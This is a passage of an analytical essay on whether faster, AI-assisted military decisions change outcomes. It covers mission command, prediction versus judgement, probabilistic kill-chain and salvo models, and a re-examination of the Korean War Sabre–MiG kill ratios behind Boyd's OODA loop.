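4. Units that know their commander's intent can coordinate well enough without waiting for orders.

Therefore the units in contact should make the choice, with AI to help them.

A field test by Royce GEO, an American analytics company, supports the claim about portable computers. The company ran a slimmed-down image-recognition program on a portable computer that received satellite pictures through Starlink. Its founder said such work once needed a 160-pound antenna and three men to carry it, and now needs one person with a laptop and a backpack. Kaushal thinks AI could also let a small forward command post plan a complex operation and coordinate like a large headquarters without being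 such an easy target.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe how the information might flow. Units send up large amounts of raw data. Software organises the data into linked records, which they call condensation, then picks out the few items that matter to each unit, which they call distillation. Units therefore send up more data than they receive. Matei and Reed regard this as an advantage, citing research in which decisions improved with more information up to a point and then got worse. In their example, a Ukrainian captain's screen shows an armoured column halted three kilometres to the north. He requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the rest of the battlefield.

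The captain in this scheme is less independent than he appears. A person or program decided that he needed to know about the column and not about a second one five kilometres to the east. If the link fails, he loses the alerts as well as the orders. Matei and Reed also recognise that data flowing upwards could tempt senior commanders to micromanage every tactical decision. The French Army has already complained that centralising digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

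The premise about coordination is the least secure. Jamming that cuts a company off from its division may well cut it off from the neighbouring company too. Two companies with identical software might then send their drones at the same launcher and leave another one alone. An agreed boundary between them solves that problem, but it doesn't help a missile battery 800 kilometres away time its fire so that its missiles arrive just after the drones. Kott suggested that AI could preserve some coordination by routing messages around jammed relays and by holding back video when target coordinates need the capacity. Without any link, though, units can coordinate only through plans and habits formed beforehand, which may be enough for a platoon attack but are a poor basis for a campaign.

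### Judgement when prediction is cheap

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) make an objection that applies to all three positions. They describe machine learning as statistical prediction, which fills in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. A decision also needs judgement about what matters, such as how much destroying the launcher is worth if there are people in the house beside it. When machine learning makes prediction easier, people use it in more decisions. Each of these needs data and judgement, so both become more valuable.

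On this view, AI works best where the data are good and people can say clearly in advance what they want, as in routine logistics, but these conditions are often missing in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack each other's data and judgement, and armed forces to become more complicated as they try to protect both. They therefore doubt that war will become fast and robotic.

A simple rule shows how prediction and judgement fit together. Suppose that an air defence system puts the probability that an approaching object is an enemy missile at p. Let M be the harm if the crew holds fire and the object is a missile, and let W be the harm if the crew fires and it is something harmless. Holding fire then has an expected harm of pM, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − p)W. Firing is better when

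p > W / (W + M)

Software can estimate p, the probability that an object is a missile, but people have to set W, the harm of firing at a harmless object, and M, the harm of letting a missile through. Far out at sea, a wrong shot may waste only an interceptor. If M is 100 and W is 1, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a missile. Near a busy airport, the harmless object may be an airliner. If W is therefore 900 and M is still 100, the threshold is 90 percent. The crew should then fire at an object with a 50 percent chance of being a missile if it is far out at sea, but not if it is near the airport.

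The same rule also shows a limit to the objection. If prediction became good enough that p was nearly always close to 0 or 1, the exact threshold would seldom matter, and the judgement behind it would matter less in each engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest where the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors, or where the question is what the war is for, which sensor data cannot settle.

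### From loop to arrow

White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks that armed forces are replacing the OODA loop with such thresholds, often without noticing. In his account, observing and orienting first merge into recognition, as when an F-35 combines its radar, cameras and data links into a single image on the pilot's visor. Systems then begin to anticipate, for example by forecasting days ahead where an enemy will set up defences. Finally, software makes a prediction and acts on it as soon as its confidence passes a preset level. White calls this stage "predict-act" and compares it to an arrow because it runs one way and, unlike the loop, gives no chance to reflect.

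He finds the last stage already at work in automated air defences and in Ukrainian drones that finish their attacks under jamming. People still have a role in it, but earlier, when they set the conditions under which the machine will act. White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less in a fast defensive battle. He also wants systems to default to standby or defensive postures when uncertain, special teams to try fooling their own side's AI, and staffs to reconstruct machine-made plans by hand at random intervals.

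A confidence threshold blocks only the predictions that the software scores low. Software trained on past battles may give a wrong prediction a high score when an enemy does something new or feeds it false signals. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent does not help if a decoy scores 99.5. White's tests with deliberate deception therefore matter more than his adjustable thresholds, because they can show whether the score is reliable.

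White exaggerates the break with Boyd. Boyd's 1995 sketch already had an arrow from orientation straight to action, so acting without a separate decision is not new. The difference is that a machine's orientation changes less readily than a person's. A sergeant fooled by a decoy in the morning may look harder in the afternoon, but a trained model typically keeps making the same mistake, on every drone that runs it, until somebody corrects it.

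### Tactical choices with strategic effects

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the compromise of giving machines the tactical decisions and keeping people in charge of strategy will do little to contain the effects of automation. Software that filters and interprets data for a commander gradually shapes the commander's judgement as well, so nobody can say exactly where the machine's part ends. Tactical decisions can also have large political consequences. For example, an automated battery that shoots down a neutral country's aircraft may turn that country into an enemy.

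Johnson goes further and claims that AI cannot reliably complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment. His evidence for this is weaker, because part of it concerns the machine learning of 2022 and AI has improved a great deal since. His point about spillover does not depend on what the software can do, because even an accurate system can attack a target whose political importance nobody told it about.

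He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied why complicated systems fail. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so the people closest to a fault need the freedom to work out what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with almost no slack, so the response has to be immediate and uniform, which calls for central control. A system could be both, such as a group of warships whose automated defences share radar tracks. If one track is false, each crew needs time and freedom to question it, but every ship may fire before any crew has finished. Moving authority to the fleet commander or to the crews does not solve this problem. Requiring each ship to confirm a track with its own radar before firing would add slack and ease the problem, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed for which the navy automated the defences.

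Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that authority shift as conditions change. People would approve actions where escalation is the main danger and only supervise where tempo matters most. Throughout, they would also stay "near the loop", shaping the system's aims and thresholds. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly recommends that commanders take back control for a complex joint attack and then delegate it again.

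Either scheme needs a rule for when authority moves, and every unit has to know that it has moved, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming communications links. Annett's criteria can also conflict. In the opening minutes of a war between nuclear powers, tempo and the risk of escalation would both be at their highest, so commanders would have to choose between letting the machines proceed to keep pace and approving each action themselves to limit escalation.

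## Models of when a faster decision changes the outcome

The value of a faster decision depends on how long the other steps in an attack take. The National Research Council's inequality compares the length of an attack with the target's dwell time, so it shows only whether the attack is short enough. *Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020) replaces the fixed estimates in such comparisons with probabilities, because a launcher crew may drive off after four minutes one day and forty the next.

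### The chance that the target is still there

The three delays in the Council's inequality add up to a total, T:

T = sensing time + decision time + delivery time

Sensing here means the identification time in that inequality, and delivery means the weapon's flight. Suppose that crews stay for τ minutes on average, and that a crew is equally likely to leave in the next minute whether it has just arrived or has been there for an hour. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The chance that the target is still there when the weapon lands is then

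P = exp(−T/τ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that τ is 10 minutes, and that one headquarters takes 10 minutes to decide while another decides instantly.

| Sensing and delivery together | Ten-minute decision | Instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 50 minutes | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The instant decision multiplies the chance by about 2.7 in both rows, because saving d minutes always multiplies it by exp(d/τ). A manufacturer could truthfully claim in either case that its software nearly triples the hits, but out of a thousand launchers, the attackers would catch about 518 more when the other delays total two minutes and about four more when they total fifty. Decision time therefore becomes more important as sensors and weapons get faster. An armed drone already overhead removes most of the other delays, so the wait for approval may be the longest step left.

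Rice (2022), in *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics*, instead holds the time window constant and lets the length of each step vary at random. In his example, finding takes three minutes on average, fixing two and a half, tracking two, targeting one and engaging half a minute. The average total is nine minutes, but the attacker needs a window of more than twelve minutes for an 80 percent chance of finishing, because some attempts take much longer than average.

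Setting the targeting time in Rice's formula to zero, which represents an instant decision, raises the chance of finishing within a six-minute window from 28 to 38 percent. With a two-minute window, the chance rises only from 1 to 3 percent, because the sensors rarely finish in time. With a twenty-minute window, it rises by less than one percentage point from about 97.5 percent, because the attacker usually has enough time already.

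Rice emphasizes that when the window is shorter than about eight to ten minutes, saving a second on engaging, the fastest step, helps more than saving a second on finding, the slowest. But engaging takes only thirty seconds, so there is little time to save. At every window he lists, a 10 percent cut in finding time helps more than a 10 percent cut in any other step.

### When the fast decision is less accurate

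People often take time over a decision because they are checking something. Suppose that the instant decision picks the right target 80 percent of the time and the ten-minute decision 95 percent. With two minutes of other delay, the chances of hitting the right target are

fast: 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66

slow: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.29

The fast decision wins easily if a wrong strike costs nothing. Now suppose that a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a right one does good, perhaps because the truck belongs to a relief agency. The expected values become

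fast: 0.82 × (0.80 − 3 × 0.20) = 0.16

slow: 0.30 × (0.95 − 3 × 0.05) = 0.24

and the slow decision wins. This assumes that a wrongly chosen truck drives off as readily as a launcher does. If the wrong target is a house, which stays where it is, the values fall to 0.05 and 0.14, and the slow decision is still ahead.

The same reasoning shows how long it is worth checking. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), which uses the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems as an example, treats the value of an outcome as depending on the action, the true state of the system and the delay before anyone acts. More information makes the right action more likely, but the delay reduces what that action is worth. For the launcher, each extra minute reduces the strike's expected value by about 10 percent, because τ is 10 minutes. If a wrong strike does no harm, raising accuracy from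 80 to 95 percent justifies a wait of at most 1.7 minutes. If a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is nearly 14 minutes. The delays before and after the decision do not affect these figures, because they reduce the value of a fast and a slow choice by the same proportion.

The calculation is the same whether software, a pilot or a general decides, but each would have a different accuracy, which somebody would have to measure.

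### Speed and accuracy over a campaign

Gaver and Jacobs (2002), in *Battlespace/Information War (BAT/IW)*, varied both delay and accuracy in a model of a 25-day campaign. Each day 1,000 enemy vehicles enter a region. The defenders' sensors detect them, classify them as hard or soft targets and put them on a list, and 100 missile shooters and 100 aircraft attack the listed targets. The defenders lose track of a listed target after an hour on average. After each shot, the sensors also judge whether the vehicle is dead. If they wrongly judge that it is alive, the wreck goes back on the list and the defenders shoot at it again. Gaver and Jacobs calculated average numbers from equations and did not simulate individual shots.

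| Delay per shot | Classification correct | Damage reports correct | Vehicles killed, of 25,000 | Weapons fired | Weapons per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 14,200 | 52,300 | 3.68 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 50% | 23,400 | 90,500 | 3.86 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 100% | 21,200 | 39,200 | 1.85 |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 24,600 | 34,700 | 1.41 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 25,000 | 35,400 | 1.42 |

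Halving the delay clearly helps when information is poor. It also cuts the defenders' losses from nearly eight aircraft to between one and two, because enemy vehicles are destroyed before they can shoot as often. A slower force with perfect information destroys slightly more vehicles than the fast force with poor information, and uses fewer than two-fifths as many weapons. That difference would be crucial for a force short of weapons. If each force had 50,000 weapons and used the same number per kill as before, the fast force with poor information would destroy about 13,000 vehicles and the slow force with poor information about 13,600, so speed would not increase the number destroyed.

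With the one-hour delay and poor information, doubling how often the sensors swept the region lowered kills from 15,400 to 14,200. The sensors put wrecks back on the target list sooner, and the shooters spent time on them while live vehicles escaped.

The model probably overstates the value of a faster decision. In its equations, each shooter is busy with one target for the whole delay, so halving the delay also doubles the number of shots they can take in a day. A headquarters that approves several targets in parallel already avoids most of that waiting and would gain less from deciding faster.

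### Delays that a faster decision cannot remove

Physical delays are millions of times longer in some kinds of fight than in others. Most of the figures below are rough calculations from typical speeds and distances. The hypersonic figure comes from Rice, and the air-planning cycle from *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets*.

| What takes the time | Rough length | One minute of deciding, as a share of it |
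|---|---|---|
| Small drone, first seen 500 metres away, reaches its target | 14 seconds | More than 400% |
| Missile skimming the sea travels from a ship's radar horizon to the ship | 90 seconds | 65% |
| Mach 5 weapon flies 1,000 kilometres | Just under 10 minutes | 10% |
| Subsonic cruise missile flies 1,000 kilometres | A little over an hour | 1.5% |
| Ground crew prepares a fighter for its next flight | 2 to 4 hours | Under 1% |
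| A small group of imaging satellites returns to the same place | Several hours | Under 1% |
| Air headquarters plans and carries out a day's attacks | 3 days | 0.02% |
| Cargo ship sails from San Diego to Guam | 11 days | 0.006% |
| Factory delivers a newly ordered guided missile | Often 2 years or more | Practically zero |

Missile defence and close combat with drones are limited by decision time. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves at about 28 kilometres. Suppose the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the ship's interceptors fly at 900, and the crew waits for the result of each shot before deciding on another. If each decision takes thirty seconds, the crew can complete two interception attempts before the missile is within three kilometres. With ten-second decisions it can complete three, and a system that decides instantly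 can complete seven. Saving a few seconds per decision therefore gives the ship more chances to survive.

Air campaigns depend more on how many aircraft can be in the right place than on how quickly attacks are approved. Gaver and Jacobs assumed that each of 100 aircraft spends one hour over the region and then eleven away, so about eight are overhead at any time. Faster approval would help those eight attack sooner but would not increase the number overhead. In a war that outlasts both sides' missile stocks, the rate of fire depends on factory deliveries, and faster decisions may only use up the stocks earlier.

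Decisions can take up much of the time in a slow process. Planning and tasking take two of the three days in the air-planning cycle. Suppose an air defence battery moves every 24 hours on average. A strike that arrives three days after the staff started planning it would have a 5 percent chance of finding the battery in place. If software cut the two days of planning and tasking to six hours, the chance would rise to 29 percent. Saving hours of staff work could matter more than any time saved in the final approval.

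### Firing first

Unlike the target in the launcher example, warships shoot back at the force hunting them, so their commanders want to strike first. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, developed the salvo model for such fights. According to Wills (2022), it grew out of his research into combat from the Second World War to the age of cruise missiles, and it has become a standard way to analyse missile battles at sea.

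Earlier models of gunfire, usually named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, treat losses as continuous. Suppose two equal forces can each destroy 1 percent of the other per minute, and one starts firing three minutes early. The late side loses about 3 percent of its units before it replies, so starting with about 3 percent more units would offset the delay. Missiles, by contrast, arrive together, and one salvo can do most of the damage in a battle. Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, made this the first of his laws of salvo warfare, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) published.

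Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the basic equation. In words,

ships put out of action = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable one ship

CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains that jamming, decoys and interceptors can all stop missiles. The calculated losses cannot be less than zero or more than the number of ships in the target fleet.

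Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, used the equation to measure the value of firing first. In his example, four Blue ships fight five identical Red ships. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and can stop two incoming ones, and three hits disable a ship.

1. If both sides fire at once, Red's 20 missiles meet eight interceptions. The other 12 hit and disable all four Blue ships. Blue's 16 missiles meet ten interceptions, and the remaining six disable two Red ships.
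2. If Blue's salvo lands before Red fires, Blue still disables two Red ships. Only three are left to reply with 12 missiles. Blue stops eight, and the other four do damage worth 1.33 ships.

With these numbers, a ship that fires first is worth 1.74 ships that fire second. Firing first gains nothing if the other side can stop the whole salvo. For example, eight Red ships can stop all 16 of Blue's missiles and destroy all four Blue ships, whichever side fires first.

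Armstrong also applied a version with random hits to the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, in which American and Japanese carriers launched air strikes at each other at about the same time. With two carriers on each side, the Americans lose an average of 1.82 carriers in the model if both sides strike at once and 0.17 if the Americans strike first. Striking first helps the Americans more than a third carrier would. A single American carrier would gain almost nothing by striking first, because it has too few aircraft to cripple two opponents.

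Armstrong took the order of firing as given, so his results do not show how often a quicker decision would change it. A fleet gains the full benefit of firing first only if its missiles land before the enemy launches, so its lead must be longer than the missiles' flight time. Suppose two fleets 200 kilometres apart detect each other at the same moment, and Blue decides in two minutes and Red in five. Subsonic missiles need about 11 minutes to cover the distance, so Red fires long before Blue's missiles arrive, and the exchange is in effect simultaneous. Blue's three-minute advantage makes no difference unless Blue also detects Red much earlier. If both sides have Mach 5 missiles, which cover the distance in about two minutes, Blue's salvo lands about a minute before Red decides.

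Faster missiles can therefore make fast decisions more important. Rice quotes a 2016 study from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power research centre, which concluded instead that hypersonic weapons would give commanders more time to reflect. That is correct when the target is a launcher that cannot hit the attacker, because commanders can use every minute saved on the flight to decide. But when two fleets both have the missile, each also has less time before the other's salvo lands.

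### What the models leave out

Models like Hughes's are better for comparing choices, such as whether a fleet gains more from an extra ship or an earlier strike, than for predicting battles, and Hughes did not present his as a way to predict them. His basic equations leave out each side's weapon range and scouting ability, although he considered scouting crucial. He cited a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations could reproduce past naval battles once he included which ships fired, when they fired and how often they hit. Nobody knows those things before a battle, and a more complicated simulation needs them too.

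The launcher formula also treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed. The result often depends on how the enemy responds, so Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in a study for RAND, treated attacks on such targets as a game in which both sides choose their strategy. In the illustrative example, cutting the total delay from 12 minutes to two raises the chance of catching a launcher from 0.30 to 0.82, but the chance returns to 0.30 if crews respond by cutting their average stay from ten minutes to 1.7. Few crews could set up and fire that quickly, so they might instead hide among civilian trucks, which would make fast decisions less accurate, or come out less often, as Iranian crews may have done in 2026.

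The simple formula also leaves out coordination, because it puts all the delays within a command system into one number. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) joins equations for combat losses to equations in which many people on each side go through their own decision cycles and influence one another's timing. An analyst can then vary how closely a force's members are linked as well as how fast each one decides. Such a model needs figures for the strength of those links, which is much harder to measure in a real headquarters than a flight time.

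None of these calculations includes the shock that Boyd thought decisive. In Armstrong's example, the three Red ships that survive Blue's first strike fire all their missiles in reply. If confusion halved their fire, they would send six missiles instead of 12, and Blue could stop all six and would lose no ships. Leaving out shock may make the models understate the value of speed. But the halving is an invented figure, and a surprised crew might instead fire all its missiles at once for fear of losing them.

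## The combat record: Korea, later air fighting and ground campaigns

Boyd thought confusion harmed an armed force more than lost time did, but the models of salvos and kill chains leave it out. Combat records at least reflect any confusion that occurred. The example that did most to persuade people of the OODA loop comes from the Korean War (1950–1953), in which American F-86 Sabre pilots fought Soviet, Chinese and North Korean MiG-15 pilots.

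### Boyd's puzzle

In its final report on the Korean War, the American air command in the region claimed ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost. In 1977, Boyd put the figure at about 11 to 1 and found it odd, because the MiG seemed at least as good an aircraft. It climbed and accelerated better, flew higher and could hold a tighter turn. American pilots generally had more training and experience, but Boyd did not think that explained so wide a gap.

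He settled on two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering in a car, let the pilot switch manoeuvres quickly. Suppose a MiG is behind a Sabre and both are turning left. The Sabre pilot rolls right. The MiG pilot has to see the roll, work out the new direction and roll his aircraft with heavier controls, so he follows a little late. The Sabre pilot can see him throughout and rolls back before the MiG pilot has finished. After several reversals the MiG is no longer pointing at the Sabre, and its pilot may have lost sight of it.

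In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson traces how far this example spread. The journalist James Fallows used it in 1979 to explain Boyd's ideas to readers of *The Atlantic*, and the strategist Colin Gray quoted the 10 to 1 ratio when he ranked Boyd among the outstanding general theorists of strategy. Robinson had accepted the ratio himself in *The Blind Strategist*, but he reconsidered after the historian Michael Hankins told him that it was almost certainly wrong.

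### Why the ratio fell

A pilot who has just fired has to look away to check for other enemies, so he often counts a damaged aircraft as shot down when it later gets home. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study for an American think tank, compared claims with actual losses for December 1950 to July 1951. Sabre pilots claimed 45 MiGs, but the Soviets had lost 19. Soviet pilots claimed 37 Sabres, but the Americans had lost 14. Both sides believed they were winning easily.

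The count of American losses was also too low. The US Air Force attributed only 110 of its 224 lost Sabres to enemy action, a share that the Russian historian Igor Seidov considered suspiciously small. According to the American historian Thomas Cleaver, the Air Force did not record a Sabre that got back to base as a combat loss, even if it never flew again.

Robinson collected the later estimates. Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer, split the war into two periods in 1985. Kenneth Werrell revised the overall figure in 2005, as did Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson in 2012 and Cleaver in 2019.

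| Estimate | MiG-15s shot down per Sabre lost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official wartime figure | 10 | Whole war |
| Kross | 4.9 | To December 1952 |
| Kross | 20 | Last six months |
| Werrell | 8.2 | Whole war |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 | Whole war |
| Dildy and Thompson | 1.4 | Against two elite Soviet divisions |
| Dildy and Thompson | 9.1 | Against all other MiG units |
| Stillion | 1.4 | Soviet MiGs, December 1950 to July 1951 |
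| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 | Whole war |

Historians have not agreed on the Sabre's kill ratio against the MiG. Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, calls 5 or 6 to 1 reasonable in Air & Space's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* still gives about 8 to 1. The British historian Michael Napier declined to offer a corrected ratio because Sabres fought only MiGs, while MiGs also fought bombers and eight other types of fighter.

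The breakdown by opponent is more useful than the total. If Dildy and Thompson's three ratios are right, the two elite Soviet divisions shot down about 42 percent of the Sabres lost but suffered only about 10 percent of the MiG losses. The ratio changed more than sixfold depending on who flew the MiG, so the Sabre's canopy and controls cannot by themselves explain the difference.

More responsive controls may explain part of the improvement in Sabre results. Later Sabres had more responsive controls than the original F-86A, but the best of them, the F-86F, reached Korea only after the elite Soviet divisions had left, so the aircraft got better while the opposition got worse. A fair test of Boyd's explanation would compare old and new Sabres against the same Soviet division in the same months.

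### Other reasons the Sabres won

The Soviet air force rotated whole units instead of individual pilots. In early 1952 it replaced its elite divisions with two inexperienced ones, which had no veterans to learn from. Kross attributed the 20 to 1 ratio to the departure of the Soviet pilots in January 1953. That date is probably too early, since Robinson writes that the Soviets began withdrawing MiGs after Stalin's death that March. Sabre numbers had also risen sharply by then, and the remaining Soviet pilots avoided fights because nobody wanted to be the last to die.

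Taylor (1986), in *MIG Operations in Korea*, accepted the 10 to 1 ratio but described how much the quality of MiG pilots varied. Colonel Ben Preston, who commanded a Sabre group, told an interviewer that he could see each new class arrive. For several days the novices flew about 5,000 feet above the Sabres in ragged formation and watched. Then their instructors made diving passes at the Americans and climbed away, and finally the whole class attacked. Trainees who got separated were easy victims. An instructor who had lost his pupil, flying the same type of aircraft as the trainees, could match a Sabre pilot's every trick until both ran low on fuel.

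Weapons also mattered. The Sabre had six fast-firing machine guns and, in later models, a sight that measured range by radar. MiG pilots aimed slow-firing cannon with an optical sight. Taylor reports that many Sabre pilots admitted they survived only because the MiG pilot behind them had a slow cannon and poor aim. In those fights the MiG pilot had won the contest of manoeuvre that Boyd described but failed to shoot down the Sabre.

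A 1955 study at the University of Chicago found that the Air Force had credited Sabre pilots with many MiGs they had never fired at. The MiG pilots had lost control and crashed or bailed out. At very high speed the MiG could flip into a spin, a fault Soviet pilots called *valezhka*. Robinson concludes that such losses had nothing to do with decision cycles. That may go too far, because a frightened pilot trying to shake off a Sabre is more likely to push his aircraft to the speed at which it flips.

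American pilots also ambushed MiGs over their own airfields in China, often in breach of the rules. According to Seidov, almost half of the two inexperienced Soviet divisions' MiG losses between January and August 1952 happened during take-off or landing. Soviet commanders wanted to hide their part in the war, so they barred pilots from crossing the coast or approaching the front line, which let damaged American aircraft escape out to sea.

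A loss ratio between Sabres and MiGs also leaves out the MiG pilots' main task, which was to stop bombers. On 23 October 1951 about 140 MiGs met a daylight bombing raid and destroyed three B-29s despite an escort of 28 F-84s. Cleaver thinks the Soviets achieved their aim of stopping the Americans from bombing North Korea at will. If he is right, the MiG pilots may have done their job even though they mostly avoided Sabres and lost more aircraft than the Sabres did when the two fought.

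### What is left of the Korean example

Around 1981 the US Army historian Roger Spiller sent Boyd a critique of "Patterns of Conflict", arguing that the loop rested on the fights between Sabres and MiGs and that classified information might undermine the data. Boyd replied with the handwritten note, which Brown reproduces, crediting the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. He added that the information he had meant was the University of Chicago's work on Korea.

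In his note, Boyd answers Spiller on where the idea came from, but he does not strengthen the Korean evidence. He had used Korea as his most prominent example of the loop in his 1978 briefing. He stopped quoting a kill ratio in the 1980s, but in 1989 he still told the Marines that, judged by the loop, the Sabre was in a sense the better aircraft. His own service gave him little reason for doubt. He arrived in late March 1953 and flew 29 missions at a time when Sabres were plentiful and Soviet pilots evasive. A year earlier James Jabara, one of the leading Sabre aces, had told a British audience that the Americans were losing about one jet for every MiG.

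American test pilots flew a MiG-15 after a North Korean defector landed one near Seoul in September 1953. They confirmed that it climbed fast and turned tightly, but found that it rolled slowly, became uncontrollable near its top speed and had a canopy that frosted over and blocked the pilot's view. They judged the Sabre far superior. They had some reason to prefer an American aircraft, but if they were right, Boyd's puzzle mostly disappears, because the MiG was not clearly the better machine. Their findings do support his choice of features, since he said a clear view and a quick roll were what mattered.

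The kill ratio against the elite Soviet divisions was about 1.4 to 1, and it reflects all the differences between the two sides, including guns, sights and the limits on pursuit. Quicker manoeuvring can explain only part of it. Robinson points out that the detailed recent histories of these battles do not mention the OODA loop, though he considers it a useful tool for pilots.

### Pilots who never saw the attack

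Better records exist for later air combat, and they point to a different advantage, surprise. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, by former US Air Force officer Barry Watts, collects them. Analysts reconstructed 112 engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one aircraft went down. Of the aircrews shot down on both sides, 81 percent did not know they were under attack or found out too late to respond effectively. Nearly 60 percent never noticed the attacker, and slightly more than 20 percent noticed just before the missile or shells hit.

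Second World War pilots had guessed much the same. Erich Hartmann, the German who shot down 352 aircraft, was sure that 80 percent of his victims never knew he was there. He described his method as see, decide, attack and break away. Stillion remarks that this looks very like Boyd's loop, but Hartmann normally went through it once and left. His fellow ace Gerhard Barkhorn called a prolonged turning fight a high-risk, low-payoff activity. A pilot has to concentrate completely to hit a turning target, so he cannot watch for other enemy aircraft. Even if he completes each cycle faster than his opponent, every extra turn makes it more likely that a third aircraft will shoot him.

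The victims lacked what Watts calls situation awareness, an accurate picture of where everyone is, what they are doing and where they will be next. This corresponds to the first half of Boyd's loop. Being able to decide in half a second does not help a pilot who has not noticed the attacker.

The analysts studied only engagements that ended in a loss, so the 81 percent figure may overstate the danger of not seeing an attacker. To measure that danger, an analyst would also need to know how many of the pilots who survived an attack had failed to see it coming.

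American trials avoid some of this problem because the organisers recorded every engagement. In the late 1970s the US military flew F-15s and F-14s over an instrumented range in Nevada against small F-5Es, which stood in for Soviet MiG-21s. One trial, ACEVAL, had 360 valid engagements and varied the number of aircraft, the ratio between the sides and which side began with help from ground controllers. Lieutenant Colonel Dvorchak, one of the analysts, found that human interactions had five times as much influence as the variables being tested, although the planners had expected radar and missile performance to decide the fights. In another trial the benefit of better equipment tended to disappear as opponents adapted.

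Pilots in those trials had to identify a target by eye before firing, so they could not use the full range of the F-15's radar missile. A simulator study that began in 1981 removed this restriction in half of its standard trials and gave one side the new AMRAAM missile. Across more than 1,200 engagements, situation awareness was still the most important factor, although the side with better equipment achieved better exchange ratios overall. Watts concludes that small advantages in awareness usually decided individual fights, and that equipment made those advantages easier or harder to gain.

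### Fighting beyond sight

Pilots can also gain time by seeing further. Someone searching the sky without a cue rarely spots another fighter more than about two nautical miles away, because sharp vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide. Stillion calculates that a glance into a small sector of sky has a 1 in 5 chance of catching a fighter at two miles and a 1 in 450 chance at seven. Radars of the 1960s could detect one at 15 miles or more. If two fighters approach head-on, each flying at 300 metres per second, they close two miles in about six seconds and 15 miles in about 46. Detecting the other fighter at 15 miles instead of two therefore gives a pilot about 40 more seconds, which is more than any pilot could save by thinking faster.

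Stillion compiled data on 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft from 1965 to 2013. Guns gave way to heat-seeking missiles that pilots had to fire from behind the target, then to heat-seekers that work from any direction, and finally to radar-guided missiles. By his count, missiles designed for use beyond visual range now account for most victories, and the turning fight, which AI programs have since flown against human pilots in simulators, has become less common. He infers that speed and agility now matter less, and sensors, stealth and long-range weapons more.

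Golan (2015) objects that the database does not record how far away each pilot was when he fired. A pilot can fire a radar-guided missile at an enemy he can see, so counting kills by missile type overstates the number made at long range. He also criticises Stillion for accepting both sides' claims from the Iran–Iraq war at face value. Exaggerated claims would distort the trend if pilots exaggerated more with some weapons than others, and long-range claims may be the least reliable because a pilot who fires from 20 miles away cannot watch the target crash. Both objections cast more doubt on the exact shares than on the direction of the trend, since American crews in Vietnam had only two confirmed kills from beyond visual range.

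Combat also showed that equipment tests can mislead. Trials before the Vietnam War had suggested that the Sparrow radar missile would hit 71 percent of the time and the Sidewinder heat-seeker 65 percent. From 1965 to 1968, the Sparrow hit 8 percent of the time and the Sidewinder 15 percent, partly because their designers had expected large bombers flying straight, but the North Vietnamese sent small fighters that turned.

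### France in 1940

William Lind, a civilian adviser and follower of Boyd, applied the argument to armies. In a 1980 article reprinted by Brown, he wrote that a side with a consistently quicker cycle can make an enemy army panic and lose before it is physically destroyed. Major General Bernard Trainor replied that Marines never seemed to face opponents "who capitulate when the rules of chess would so dictate".

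The German defeat of France in May 1940 comes closest to what Lind described. The two sides had similar numbers of divisions, and the Allies had more tanks. The Germans attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on the 13th and reached the Channel on the 20th, which cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. At Sedan the French were too slow. The local commander planned a counterattack with tanks and infantry on the evening of the 13th but did not launch it until the next morning. By then German engineers had finished a bridge, and German tanks had crossed it.

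The French made other mistakes besides deciding slowly. The high command had sent its best mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands, left Sedan to poorly trained reservists and kept few troops behind them. On 16 May Winston Churchill asked General Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, where his strategic reserve was, and Gamelin answered that he had none. A faster headquarters would have been just as short of troops. An armoured division did arrive near Sedan on the 14th with time to attack, but its corps commander made the mistake of spreading its tanks along a defensive line instead. In Boyd's terms this was a failure of orientation, but faster staff work would not have corrected it.

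### Skill and the use of forces

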